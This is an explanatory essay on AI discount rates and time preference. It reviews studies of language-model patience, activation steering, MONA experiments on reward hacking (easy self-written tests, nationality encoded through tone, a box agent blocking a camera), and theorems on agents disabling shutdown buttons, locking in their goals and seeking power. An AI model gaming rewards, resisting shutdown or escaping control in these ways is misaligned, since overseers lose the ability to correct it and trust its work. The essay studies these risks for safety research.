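### Changing the preference from inside

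Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined Qwen3-4B's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. They found that activations for different time horizons formed ordered clusters, from seconds to centuries. The activations therefore contained information about deadlines, even though the model often failed to use it.

To find where in the model the preference arises, the researchers replaced activations from one prompt with activations from another and checked whether the answer changed. This method and others pointed to parts of layers 17 to 35. The information about time horizons became a clear preference for the short or long term between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply.

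They then tried to change the preference through "steering". They found a direction in the model's activations that separated short-term from long-term answers, and added a multiple of it while the model was running. This pushed the model towards long-term answers, and subtracting it did the reverse. The strongest reported effect was at layer 22, where steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. That would raise a 50% probability of a long-term answer to 77%.

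Steering the model towards the short term also made its open-ended answers focus on immediate problems, while steering it towards the long term made them more strategic. Slightly stronger steering lowered the quality of the text.

The experiment is better evidence of a causal effect than a questionnaire, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its answers moved in both directions. But they steered one small model, mostly on one kind of financial choice, and they call their evidence suggestive. They don't claim to have found a discount rate that an engineer could set to 2%. The layers aren't devoted to time, since researchers could also read the reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated, from many of them with about 95% accuracy.

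### Why the results disagree

The studies asked different models to make different choices, and they didn't all measure the same thing.

| Study | Models | Choice or task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Nine, of which three passed the competence test | $1,000 in 1 month to 50 years, or up to $1,000 now | All three discounted more steeply than people |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Various sizes, including GPT-4o | $1,000 now, or $500–$30,000 in 1–60 months | Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better |
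| Fish and colleagues | Released May 2024 to November 2025 | Single questions about patience, with 36 variants | Recent models were mostly coherent, and wording mattered little |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | Twelve | 13–20 cents in 1 week, or 20 cents in 4 weeks | Only two models reliably followed instructions about time orientation |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 | $6–$80 sooner, or $7–$85 up to 180 days later | Most showed no coherent discounting |
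| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Language models, including 4B and 8B versions | The Kirby questionnaire | k was three to eight times lower than in people |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, deadline test | Thirty | $20,000 in 6 months, or $100,000–$500,000 in 10 years | Only some of the most capable models were coherent |

The clearest contradiction is between *LLM economicus?*, which found models less patient than people, and the Kirby results, in which models were more patient. Models may have changed in the two years between the studies, but the studies also used human baselines from different experiments.

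The range of delays tested could alone reverse whether a model looks more patient than people. The people in Thaler's study discounted much more steeply over a month than over ten years, so a model with a constant rate of 50% a year would look far more patient than them over a month and far less patient over ten years. *LLM economicus?* included delays of up to fifty years, while the Kirby questionnaire mostly uses much shorter ones.

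People usually discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. A model that had learned this pattern would look more impatient about 20 cents than about $1,000. To compare models fairly, researchers would need to give them all the same sums and delays.

The tests also differ in whom the model is choosing for. *Utility Engineering* asked which of two states of the world a model would prefer, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues often asked it to answer as a particular person. Ross and colleagues tested how such roles affect GPT-4's attitudes to risk and loss, though not its patience. GPT-4 responded differently when it played a teenager or a pensioner than when it advised one. If patience varies in the same way, a model's advice about a pension may reveal little about how it would pursue a goal of its own.

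### Could the answers be imitation?

Language models learn from text that includes economics textbooks, interest rates and published experiments on discounting, so a model could answer these questions by recalling what people usually say. Ross and colleagues reworded the original experiments to make this less likely, but they accept that they can't rule it out.

Mazyaki and colleagues asked some systems to explain their answers. DeepSeek's explanation for choosing question 7 was that it had no use for money and had estimated what a typical person would choose. It also mentioned research by the economist David Laibson and people's tendency to discount hyperbolically. Qwen3 also described its answer as a simulation of human behaviour. When the researchers repeated the question, DeepSeek's answer changed from 7 to 5 and Qwen3's from 5 to 4. Both systems described their two answers as plausible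 for a human.

We shouldn't take these explanations as accurate reports of how the systems reached their answers, because a model generates its explanation afterwards and may produce whatever sounds reasonable. Gemini first described its choice as a "personal valuation", then called it hypothetical when the researchers asked how it knew. Still, the explanations show that these systems can describe the experiment and its usual result, so imitation is a realistic possibility.

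Imitation would also explain why hyperbolic curves fit larger models better. A larger model is generally better at predicting human writing, and people's choices often follow a hyperbolic curve. But a model that had developed its own preferences by reasoning about risk could produce the same curve, according to Sozou's argument about uncertain hazards. To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary the facts instead of asking more of the same questions. They could tell a model that a payment is guaranteed, that it can borrow freely at 4%, or that the hazard is a known constant, and see whether its choices change as they should for an agent with its own stake in the money.

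### Does a model want the money?

A choice between two payments reveals time preference only if the chooser wants to be paid. None of these experiments gave a model money it could spend. In most cases the conversation would end long before the later payment was due, so an agent that cared only about the copy of itself in that conversation would have no reason to prefer either option. An agent that cared about something else might want money as a means, but there was nothing in the questions for it to buy.

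Another experiment by Tak and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that models treat such money as their own. They asked models for the most they would pay for ordinary objects, such as a mug or a notebook, and the least they would accept for them. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay for it. Qwen3-4B offered to buy at an average of $7.89 and sell at $5.17, so it would lose $2.72 each time it bought and resold an object. The other models' selling prices were also lower than their buying prices.

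Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to name prices that seem fair to the other person. A similar habit could lead a model to choose a later, larger sum because that is sensible financial advice, even if the model has no preference about when or whether anyone receives the money.

Even if an agent did want money, its choices might not reveal its pure time preference, because access to savings and loans could affect those choices, just as it affects people's. Questions about things an agent values directly, such as how much of its assigned task it completes and when, would avoid some of this problem, but researchers would first need to establish that the agent values those things.

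### The effect of option order

Order effects can hide a preference or create the appearance of one. A model that always picks the first option will look extremely impatient if the sooner payment always comes first, and perfectly patient if the later one does. If researchers alternate the order and average the results, the model will seem indifferent between every pair of payments.

Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options and averaged the answers, which prevents a preference for the first position from favouring one payment. But averaging can't recover a time preference from a model that responds only to position. Tak and colleagues noticed this problem when they tested whether models prefer known risks to unknown ones. One Olmo 3 model seemed neutral on average, but it was mostly following the order of the options.

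Reporting how often a model gives the same answer when the two payments are listed in both orders would be more informative. It would distinguish a model that regards the payments as equally good from one that hasn't compared them. This distinction matters most near the switching point, from which researchers infer the discount rate.

### From answers to actions

A model's answers about hypothetical payments may not match its behavior when it controls real resources. Ross and colleagues state that their method assumes the two match. Mazeika and colleagues provide limited evidence of a connection. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and over 60% of the time the largest models named the option they ranked highest. This shows some consistency between two kinds of answer, but the models didn't have to give anything up, and the questions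 weren't about time.

A stronger test would let an agent invest, wait or spend over many steps, with its choices affecting a goal it was pursuing. None of the patience tests in these six studies does this. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that future work study models acting over several turns, since a model's handling of time might change as the interaction continues.

*EconEvals* also has agents act for 100 periods in a separate set of tests. The agents buy equipment within a budget, assign workers to tasks or set prices, and learn how the simulated business works by trial and error. They sometimes need to accept worse results now to gather information that will help later. Fish and colleagues found that early models explored too little, which could look like impatience.

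A low score could equally be due to poor planning, as with the chess program that takes the bait. The researchers also chose the objective in these tests, so even a high score doesn't show how much an agent would care about period 100 if it could choose its own objective.

Bargaining experiments come closer to measuring an agent's own discount rate, because an impatient negotiator should accept a worse deal to avoid delay. Fish and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Deng and colleagues in which two language-model agents negotiated. A preliminary analysis suggested that the agents had "some kind of internal discount factors". But an agent might also accept a poor offer because it is agreeable or bad at bargaining, so researchers would need to vary how much delay reduces the payoff while keeping the rest of the negotiation the same.

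An investment test could separate planning from patience in a similar way. Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of computing time and can either use them on its task or invest them at 5% per step. If it is told to complete as much work as possible by step 50, it should invest until almost the end, and its success will measure its planning. Researchers could then remove the deadline and let the agent decide when to use the units. An agent that invested well with the deadline but used everything immediately without it would show something closer to impatience, provided that it valued the work and trusted that its investment would still be there.

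## Could designers set an AI's discount rate, and would it last?

Some people have proposed making AIs impatient so that they won't plan far ahead against us. In one online exchange, a critic of this idea pointed out that the agents with the lowest discount rates would end up determining almost the whole future of the universe. The proposer had already considered this and saw it as a reason to build a steep discount rate into every AI.

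The proposer expected people to control AIs by trading with them, which is hard with a very patient agent. An impatient AI would spend its earnings on immediate enjoyment instead of investing them. The proposer also suggested making AIs want something that only people can provide, such as praise, and making them discount future praise sharply. An AI would then have no reason to displease people now to win more praise later.

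The critic replied that a machine more powerful than us would probably get its way whatever its discount rate, so we should make sure it wants what we want. The proposer thought this wasn't enough, because our wishes will change and we will need some way to influence machines we built to serve our old wishes.

The critic is right that impatience doesn't make a powerful AI harmless. If it can take something valuable today, it has a reason to do so at any discount rate. But an AI has to become powerful first, and if that takes years of investment, impatience could discourage it from trying.

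*Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, a later proposal by EulersApprentice, would limit how far ahead an AGI's concern extends. EulersApprentice would rather have an AGI throw a brick at someone than have one patient enough to take over the world, because the brick would reveal what was wrong with its goals and help people fix them. This works only if the early failures are small. An AI that could release a deadly virus within a day would also reveal its faults quickly, but too late for anyone to benefit. *Rationalists don't care about the future* similarly argues that a well-meaning AI that didn't care about the future might neglect to settle space, but wouldn't kill most of humanity to get through a dangerous period safely.

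These proposals assume that designers can choose an AI's discount rate, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The training discount factor γ doesn't determine how heavily a trained agent's goals discount the future, and the steering experiments only shifted a small model's answers. However, researchers have tested a way to make the training itself short-sighted.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

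*MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), aims to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, where one action sets up a later reward.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on its immediate reward, as if γ were zero. To keep the system useful, an overseer also scores each action for how much it seems likely to help later on. The training therefore favours actions that maximise

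immediate reward + overseer's approval

and the system gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step. It can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that a bad program could pass. When trained with MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

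In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then use only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a second model penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

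The third experiment used a simple simulated world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both, while the fully short-sighted agent did not. But when the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with very inaccurate approval, they could find a horizon that was long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the exact approval with scores from trained classifiers and reported a trade-off between safety and capability.

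The overseer has to judge an action by how good it looks rather than by its results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers instead based approval on the results when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The model being trained soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the reward hacking returned.

MONA removes one reason for a model to learn long-term tricks, but it doesn't set the model's discount rate, and the model could already have acquired long-term goals in earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a strong "character" might pursue hacks that the reinforcement learning didn't encourage. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers.

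MONA's main drawback is that a system can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of that move. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

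### What impatience would cost

An AI that was impatient about its own goals would be less useful for any project with distant benefits. At a discount rate of 50% a year, a vaccine ready in five years counts for 13% as much as one ready now, so the AI might drop the vaccine to work on a slightly better painkiller that would be ready sooner.

An AI with a high discount rate would also disregard later harm. Suppose a method of waste disposal saves $1 million today but causes $1 billion of damage in twenty years. An AI with a 50% annual discount rate would value that damage at about $300,000 today and choose the method. A sharp cut-off is no safer, since an AI that cared about nothing beyond the next thousand years would accept any disaster in year 1,001. Defenders of a cut-off reply that people alive before then wouldn't want to live under that threat, so an AI that served them would prevent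 the disaster. This reply assumes that people would know and care about the threat.

Designers might accept these drawbacks if impatience made an AI easier to switch off. Thornley (2024) proves a theorem about this trade-off in *The Shutdown Problem*. He considers an agent with a shutdown button and uses a number, called utility, to measure how far it achieves its goals at each step. He assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, that its rankings are consistent, and that it cares only about when the button is pressed and the utility at each step.

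Thornley calls an agent minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would give up some utility now for more later. Suppose an agent would give up 1 unit now to gain 3 later. It could face two futures, one in which it keeps running and one in which people shut it down before the later step.

- If it prefers to keep running, it will also prefer giving up 1 unit and gaining 3 later to being shut down. It is therefore willing to pay 1 unit to prevent the shutdown.
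- If it prefers to be shut down, similar reasoning shows that it will sometimes pay to bring the shutdown about.
- If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

Thornley's example is an agent that tries to discover facts. He argues that, to be at all useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it also values being shut down at the second step the same as running through it and finding nothing, it will give up all 50 facts at the first step to avoid being shut down at the second.

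More patient agents will sacrifice more to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent would find 100 facts at every future step for as long as it kept running. It would give up to 100 × γ / (1 − γ) facts now to prevent shutdown at the next step, where γ is its own discount factor.

| Discount factor per step | Facts it would give up now to prevent shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 900 |
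| 0.99 | 9,900 |

If disabling the button took as much effort as finding 500 facts, the first two agents would leave it alone and the last two would disable it. An agent can therefore resist shutdown even if it seems very impatient to us. At one step a second, a discount factor of 0.99 halves the value of a discovery about a minute away, but the agent would still give up 99 seconds' worth of discoveries to stay on.

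Thornley considers impatient agents a promising idea, but points out that any degree of impatience makes an agent either less useful or harder to shut down. To make an agent more useful, designers have to make it more patient, and it will then give up more to interfere with its shutdown button. He asks whether designers can ensure that disabling the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. That will become harder as AIs grow more capable, because a task that is difficult for a weak AI may take a strong one only a moment.

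In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that results like these don't show that AIs would resist shutdown when it matters most. He responds to another of Thornley's theorems, which says that agents who prefer to stay on will try to prevent the button from being pressed. If people urgently ask an AI to stop, the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An AI that cares about people's wishes may also object to ignoring the request, just as a dog may drop something it would rather eat because its owner tells it to.

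The second point applies to the patience theorem too, since Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't mind how it avoids shutdown. But he doubts that designers could rely on training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, and a patient agent would be willing to give up a lot to find new ones. The disagreement is largely about whether AIs will generalise well from training, which neither theorem can settle.

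Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that depends on the AI being patient. Suppose an AI has learned a goal that makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state the AI can revisit gives a second goal. If the AI discounts little enough, this second goal makes it avoid shutdown, because it can collect the value shutdown had each time it returns to that state. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce either goal, and conclude that AIs will often avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because modern AIs can apply what they have learned to new situations, so a model that won't steal a garden snake, for example, probably won't steal an albino one either.

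Designers may also be able to make shutdown acceptable to an agent without making it impatient. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives but to do as well as possible in whatever time they had. The agents, which collected coins in small simulated worlds, learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such agents lose value whenever a longer life would be useful. For example, an agent that can extend a game from two steps to five will choose between the two lengths at random, however many more coins it could collect in the longer game.

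### Would an AI change its own discount rate?

If designers gave an AI a steep exponential discount rate and it could later rewrite its own goals, it would have no reason to make itself more patient. Take an AI that discounts at 10% a year and is considering a switch to 1%. After the switch, it would turn down 100 units of whatever it values to get 105 a year later. At its current rate, those 105 units are worth only about 95, so it would see that as a bad choice. The AI might still switch if someone rewarded it for switching.

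This argument applies only to pure time preference. If designers instead kept an AI impatient by threatening to replace it, they would give it a motive to escape their control.

A hyperbolic discounter does have reason to change itself. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz described two sensible responses for someone who expects to abandon a plan. They can bind themselves in advance, or choose only plans they will later want to follow.

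The earlier agent, with a k of 0.013 per day, might face a choice between $100 in a year and $150 sixty days after that. Today, it values the $150 at $23 and the $100 at $17.40, but it knows that in a year it will take the $100. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about $5.60 today to force itself to wait.

An AI that can edit its own goals could solve the problem permanently by making its later selves keep the weights it now gives to each future date. The table compares how much value an outcome would lose if it were delayed by one more year, with and without this change.

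| When the agent makes the choice | Value lost per year, unchanged agent | Value lost per year, agent that fixed its weights today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 83% | 83% |
| In 1 year | 83% | 45% |
| In 10 years | 83% | 9% |
| In 50 years | 83% | 2% |

A hyperbolic discounter whose discounting is left unchanged is equally impatient on every date, but one that locks in the weights it now gives to future dates becomes steadily more patient, because it already weights year 50 and year 51 almost equally. Designers who gave an AI human-like hyperbolic discounting to keep it short-sighted could end up with a very patient AI a few decades later.

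A limit that moves forward with the clock has a similar weakness. If an AI cares only about the next twelve months, it doesn't care today what happens in month 13, but next month it will. It therefore has reason today to stop its later self from sacrificing anything in month 12 for the sake of month 13. It could do this by replacing the moving limit with a fixed deadline, after which nothing would matter to it.

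A hyperbolic AI has a motive to change itself, but it might deal with the conflict between its earlier and later selves in another way. Strotz's second response wouldn't require the AI to rewrite itself, and the two selves might also make a bargain that both would keep.

Discounting from a fixed date can also have strange effects, even when the discounting is exponential. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* imagines an agent that still discounts from a date long past. After a century at 5% a year, an outcome on the original date would count about 130 times as much as the same outcome now. Even a 1% chance of travelling back to achieve it then would be worth more than achieving it today, so the agent would try very hard to find a time machine. The post suggests that designers keep resetting the agent's goals so that it discounts only from the present onwards, and compensate it in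 utility so that it has no reason to resist. This would work only while the designers could still change its goals.

### Does rationality require an AI to keep its goals?

So far we have assumed that a rational agent tries to keep its present goals, as Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence predicts. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable steps towards a goal, from ends-rationality, which is choosing goals for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality. They argue that an agent can give up a goal without violating means-rationality, because it no longer has the goal by the time it fails to take the steps the goal requires.

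A critic retells one of the paper's examples in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an online discussion of the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this desire unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. She paints as planned on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second, so on the paper's view she is never irrational.

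The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping that desire is a necessary step towards getting one. For the critic, the irrationality lies in failing to take that step, so it doesn't matter that she will have stopped caring by the time the wall is left unpainted.

Other critics distinguish two ways an agent can judge the future. It can use the goals it has now, in which case it will protect them, or whatever goals it will have at each later time. An agent of the second kind would want to give itself goals that are trivially easy to achieve. In the discussion, the paper's author accepts that AIs may well be the first kind, and that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. But he argues that this prediction needs assumptions about how AIs will be built and doesn't follow from rationality alone.

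The critics seem to be right about an AI that plans using its present goals. It would see that a more patient successor would make worse choices by its current standards, so it would have reason to prevent the change. The paper still gives designers a reason for caution, because an AI might be highly capable without planning this way, and its intelligence would then not prevent its discount rate from changing.

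Steep discounting also weakens an agent's motive to protect its discount rate. Suppose the value an AI places on an outcome halves with every minute of delay. It would care about a loss one hour away only about a billionth of a billionth as much as the same loss now, so it would do almost nothing to prevent someone from changing its discount rate in an hour. This would make the AI easy for its designers to correct, but also easy for anyone else with access to alter.

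### Could reflection make an AI patient?

Many philosophers think pure time preference is a mistake, and an AI that thought about its values might come to agree. Their basic argument is that when suffering happens doesn't change how much it matters. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an injury in a thousand years matters as much as one today, just as an injury a thousand miles away matters as much as one nearby.

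Because discounting compounds, someone in 1600 who discounted other people's welfare at 5% a year would have valued one contemporary's life as much as the lives of about a billion people in 2026. Few of us would accept that it was right to treat our lives as nearly worthless.

Defenders of discounting reply that people care more about the present, and that a theory of value should respect this. Consumers accept interest rates of 5%, which suggests that they would rather have things sooner. But interest rates also reflect the other reasons for discounting, so they are poor evidence of pure time preference. Even if people do have a pure time preference, they might not keep it after thinking carefully.

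Cowen and Parfit's argument would persuade an AI only if the AI already accepted something like the principle behind it, that we should treat people equally unless there is a relevant difference between them. An AI that wants to collect coins wrongs nobody by preferring coins today to coins next year. It could follow every step of the argument and conclude that none of it applies to coins, just as Parfit's imagined man could understand the arguments against ignoring pain on future Tuesdays and go on ignoring it.

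The argument is stronger for an AI that designers have trained to care about people. Impartiality and impatience conflict, so an AI trained to have both might drop the impatience. The outcome is less clear for an AI that takes its values from humanity. Some people expect it to inherit our discounting, perhaps at a rate that changes with our lifespans. Others expect it to adopt the values we would have if we were wiser, and think wiser humans would abandon pure time preference as we have abandoned slavery.

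### Would patient AIs end up with most of the resources?

Even if every AI kept its initial discount rate, the average weighted by resources could change, because patient agents save more. Suppose two AIs each own 100 units of resources that earn 5% a year. One discounts at 1% a year and the other at 10%. Every year, each spends some resources on its goals and invests the rest.

How much they should spend depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value. If each doubling of a year's spending always brings the same additional benefit, an AI with discount rate r does best to spend r / (1 + r) of its resources each year. The patient AI spends about 1% and the impatient one about 9%. Each AI's resources are then multiplied every year by

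1.05 / (1 + r)

which means growth of 4% a year for the patient AI and a decline of 4.5% for the other.

| Years | Patient AI's resources | Impatient AI's resources | Patient AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 147 | 63 | 70% |
| 50 | 697 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 4,862 | 1 | 99.98% |

Neither AI makes a mistake by its own standards. The impatient one gets what it wants early on and hardly minds being poor in fifty years. But the patient one matters more for predicting what AIs will do with most of the world's resources in a century.

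The result assumes that both AIs earn the same return. If the impatient one earned 15% while the other earned 5%, its wealth would grow slightly faster despite its higher spending. Their property also has to be secure, because a patient AI's savings would attract thieves and tax collectors. And each AI, or successors with the same goals, has to last long enough for the difference in wealth to build up. Recent models have stayed available on an API for one to two years, and in that time the patient AI would hardly get ahead before its developer replaced it.

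Humans evolved under somewhat similar pressure but didn't become perfectly patient, because people die and pass on only half their genes to each child. An AI that could hand its resources and exact goals to a successor would avoid both losses.

Competition between developers could favour patient AIs even if AIs owned nothing. Customers who want an AI to manage a five-year project won't buy one that loses interest after a week. A developer that made its AIs impatient for safety's sake would lose those customers to its rivals, unless the rivals did the same or the law required it. But these customers want the project finished, so an AI that cared only about each week's approval would satisfy them just as well, provided its overseers approved work whose benefits would come five years later.

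## Does seeking resources and power require a low discount rate?

Patient AIs might end up with most of the world's resources, but impatient ones might want those resources too. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that only an agent with long-term goals has reason to change the universe drastically. Her example is someone playing chess against the clock, who shouldn't spend time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing if they care mostly about winning that game. She adds that people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred, so developers may have little economic reason to train AIs to plan further ahead than that.

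If she is right, instrumental convergence applies only to agents with low discount rates. But her example depends on how long the investment takes. A player with ten minutes left has no time to build a chess computer but could cheat with one already running on their phone.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies mathematically whether agents with many different goals would seek power. It models the world as a finite set of states, such as the positions in a game. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to a state and receives that state's reward. Each reward function assigns a reward to every state and represents a different goal. The agent is "optimal", meaning it always chooses the action that leads to the highest total discounted reward.

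Their measure of power, which they write as POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting in state s with discount factor γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ turns the total into a weighted average reward per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

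Suppose each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one reward. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. With three states to choose from, the POWER is 3/4. Shutdown is usually a state the agent can't leave, so it has little POWER.

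Turner and colleagues prove that "most reward functions" favour certain choices, but their proof doesn't show that an AI is likely to have one of those reward functions. They take any reward function, consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. Every version counts equally, although developers would be much more likely to choose some than others.

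An invented example shows how this works and why γ matters. An agent can go left to a single final state, or right to a junction that gives no reward and, one step later, choose among three final states. It stays forever in whichever final state it reaches. Suppose the four final states give rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 per step in some order. The 0.9 state is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible orders, so an agent with a γ near 1 would go right in those 18 cases. With a γ of 0.5 it would go right in only 12, because the extra step halves the value of everything on that side. With a γ of 0.1 it would never go right.

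If the final rewards are instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, we can calculate the probability of each choice. Call the reward on the left L and the best of the three on the right M. The agent would start receiving M one step later than it would have received L, so it should go right when

γM > L

For any given M, the chance that L is less than γM is γM. M averages 3/4, so the wider branch is optimal with probability 0.75γ. If the junction also gave a random reward between 0 and 1, the probability would be 0.5 + 0.25γ.

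| γ per step | Chance that going right is optimal, if the junction pays nothing | The same, if the junction pays a random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 52.5% |

The junction on the right has a POWER of 3/4 and the state on the left has a POWER of 1/2, whatever the discount factor. An impatient agent could therefore know that going right would give it more power and still go left. But impatience makes going right less likely to be optimal than going left only if the agent has to give up some reward to reach the junction. If the junction's reward is on average as high as any other state's, going right is always at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

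The length of a step also matters. An agent that discounts at 50% a year has a γ of 2/3 if each step takes a year and about 0.999 if each step takes a day. If the junction gives no reward, the chance that the agent should go right is exactly 50% with yearly steps and almost 75% with daily steps.

Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold at every discount factor, but only if the wider branch contains a copy of the narrower one. This means the agent can do everything on the wider branch that it could do on the narrower one, just as soon, with different states in place of the originals. The invented example doesn't meet this condition, because going right always takes an extra step. Even where the theorems apply, extra options give no advantage if γ is zero, since the agent then considers only the next reward.

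Their broader theorem, which covers many cases of shutdown, applies only when γ is 1. The agent then cares about its long-run average reward, which depends on where it ends up and not on anything temporary. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

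Turner and colleagues also show that an action that gains POWER when γ is 1 still gains it when γ is very slightly lower. They leave open whether such an action would also tend to be optimal at that lower γ. In one of their examples, an action leads to a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3, but has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal because it is a detour for most goals. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1.

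### Does keeping options open lead to takeover?

Gallow also found that agents with random desires tend to favour actions that leave them more choices later. He imagines a game in which an agent is offered a different prize each day. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the agent doesn't mind waiting, today's prize has a 10% chance of being its favourite, so there is a 90% chance it will wait.

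Discounting changes this result. Suppose the agent's values for the prizes are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each day's delay halves what a prize is worth to it. It will then wait on the first day only about 27% of the time, whether there are ten prizes or ten thousand, because the later prizes are too far away to affect its choice.

Gallow doubts that a preference for options makes takeover likely. People force one another to make decisions, so an AI might face fewer choices in a world without people. A preference for options can also conflict with survival. In another of his examples, an agent can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices.

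He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to get it, because trying would take time and might fail. An AI might similarly prefer calculating digits of pi to taking a break to seize more computers. This argument is less convincing for an AI trained to produce results. Such an AI would more plausibly care about getting the digits than about how it spends its time, so a break that led to more digits would be worthwhile.

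Thorstad makes a similar distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a takeover, we would have to show that AIs would want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show this. An agent they apply to might shut itself down if it thought that was the best outcome.

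Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these four acts, most of the results would favour something other than helping, but this gives us no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Designers likewise don't choose an AI's rewards by shuffling them.

In another objection, Thorstad imagines developers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it, at any discount factor. He argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They can say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, but then the number of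 states is a poor guide to what it will choose. Or they can accept that the agent would enter Dreamland, but then developers have an easy way to make it harmless.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. To address the second point, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results to many non-optimal ways of making decisions. He also finds that when more power is at stake, a larger share of the possible settings for an agent lead it to seek power.

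In another paper, which Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different goals into an agent, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, we could learn something about the goals of trained agents by counting reward functions. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved and needs its own argument.

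Thorstad is right that a count of reward functions isn't a probability. Such a count is most useful for aspects of an agent's goals that training leaves undecided, which may include how far into the future those goals extend. Dreamland shows that even then, the result can depend on how finely we divide the world into states.

### Comparing the discount rate with growth

The theorems don't account for the use of resources to produce more resources, which is an important reason to seek them. An agent gains by investing its resources as long as their growth rate exceeds its discount rate. Whether that discount rate counts as high or low therefore depends on the return the agent can earn.

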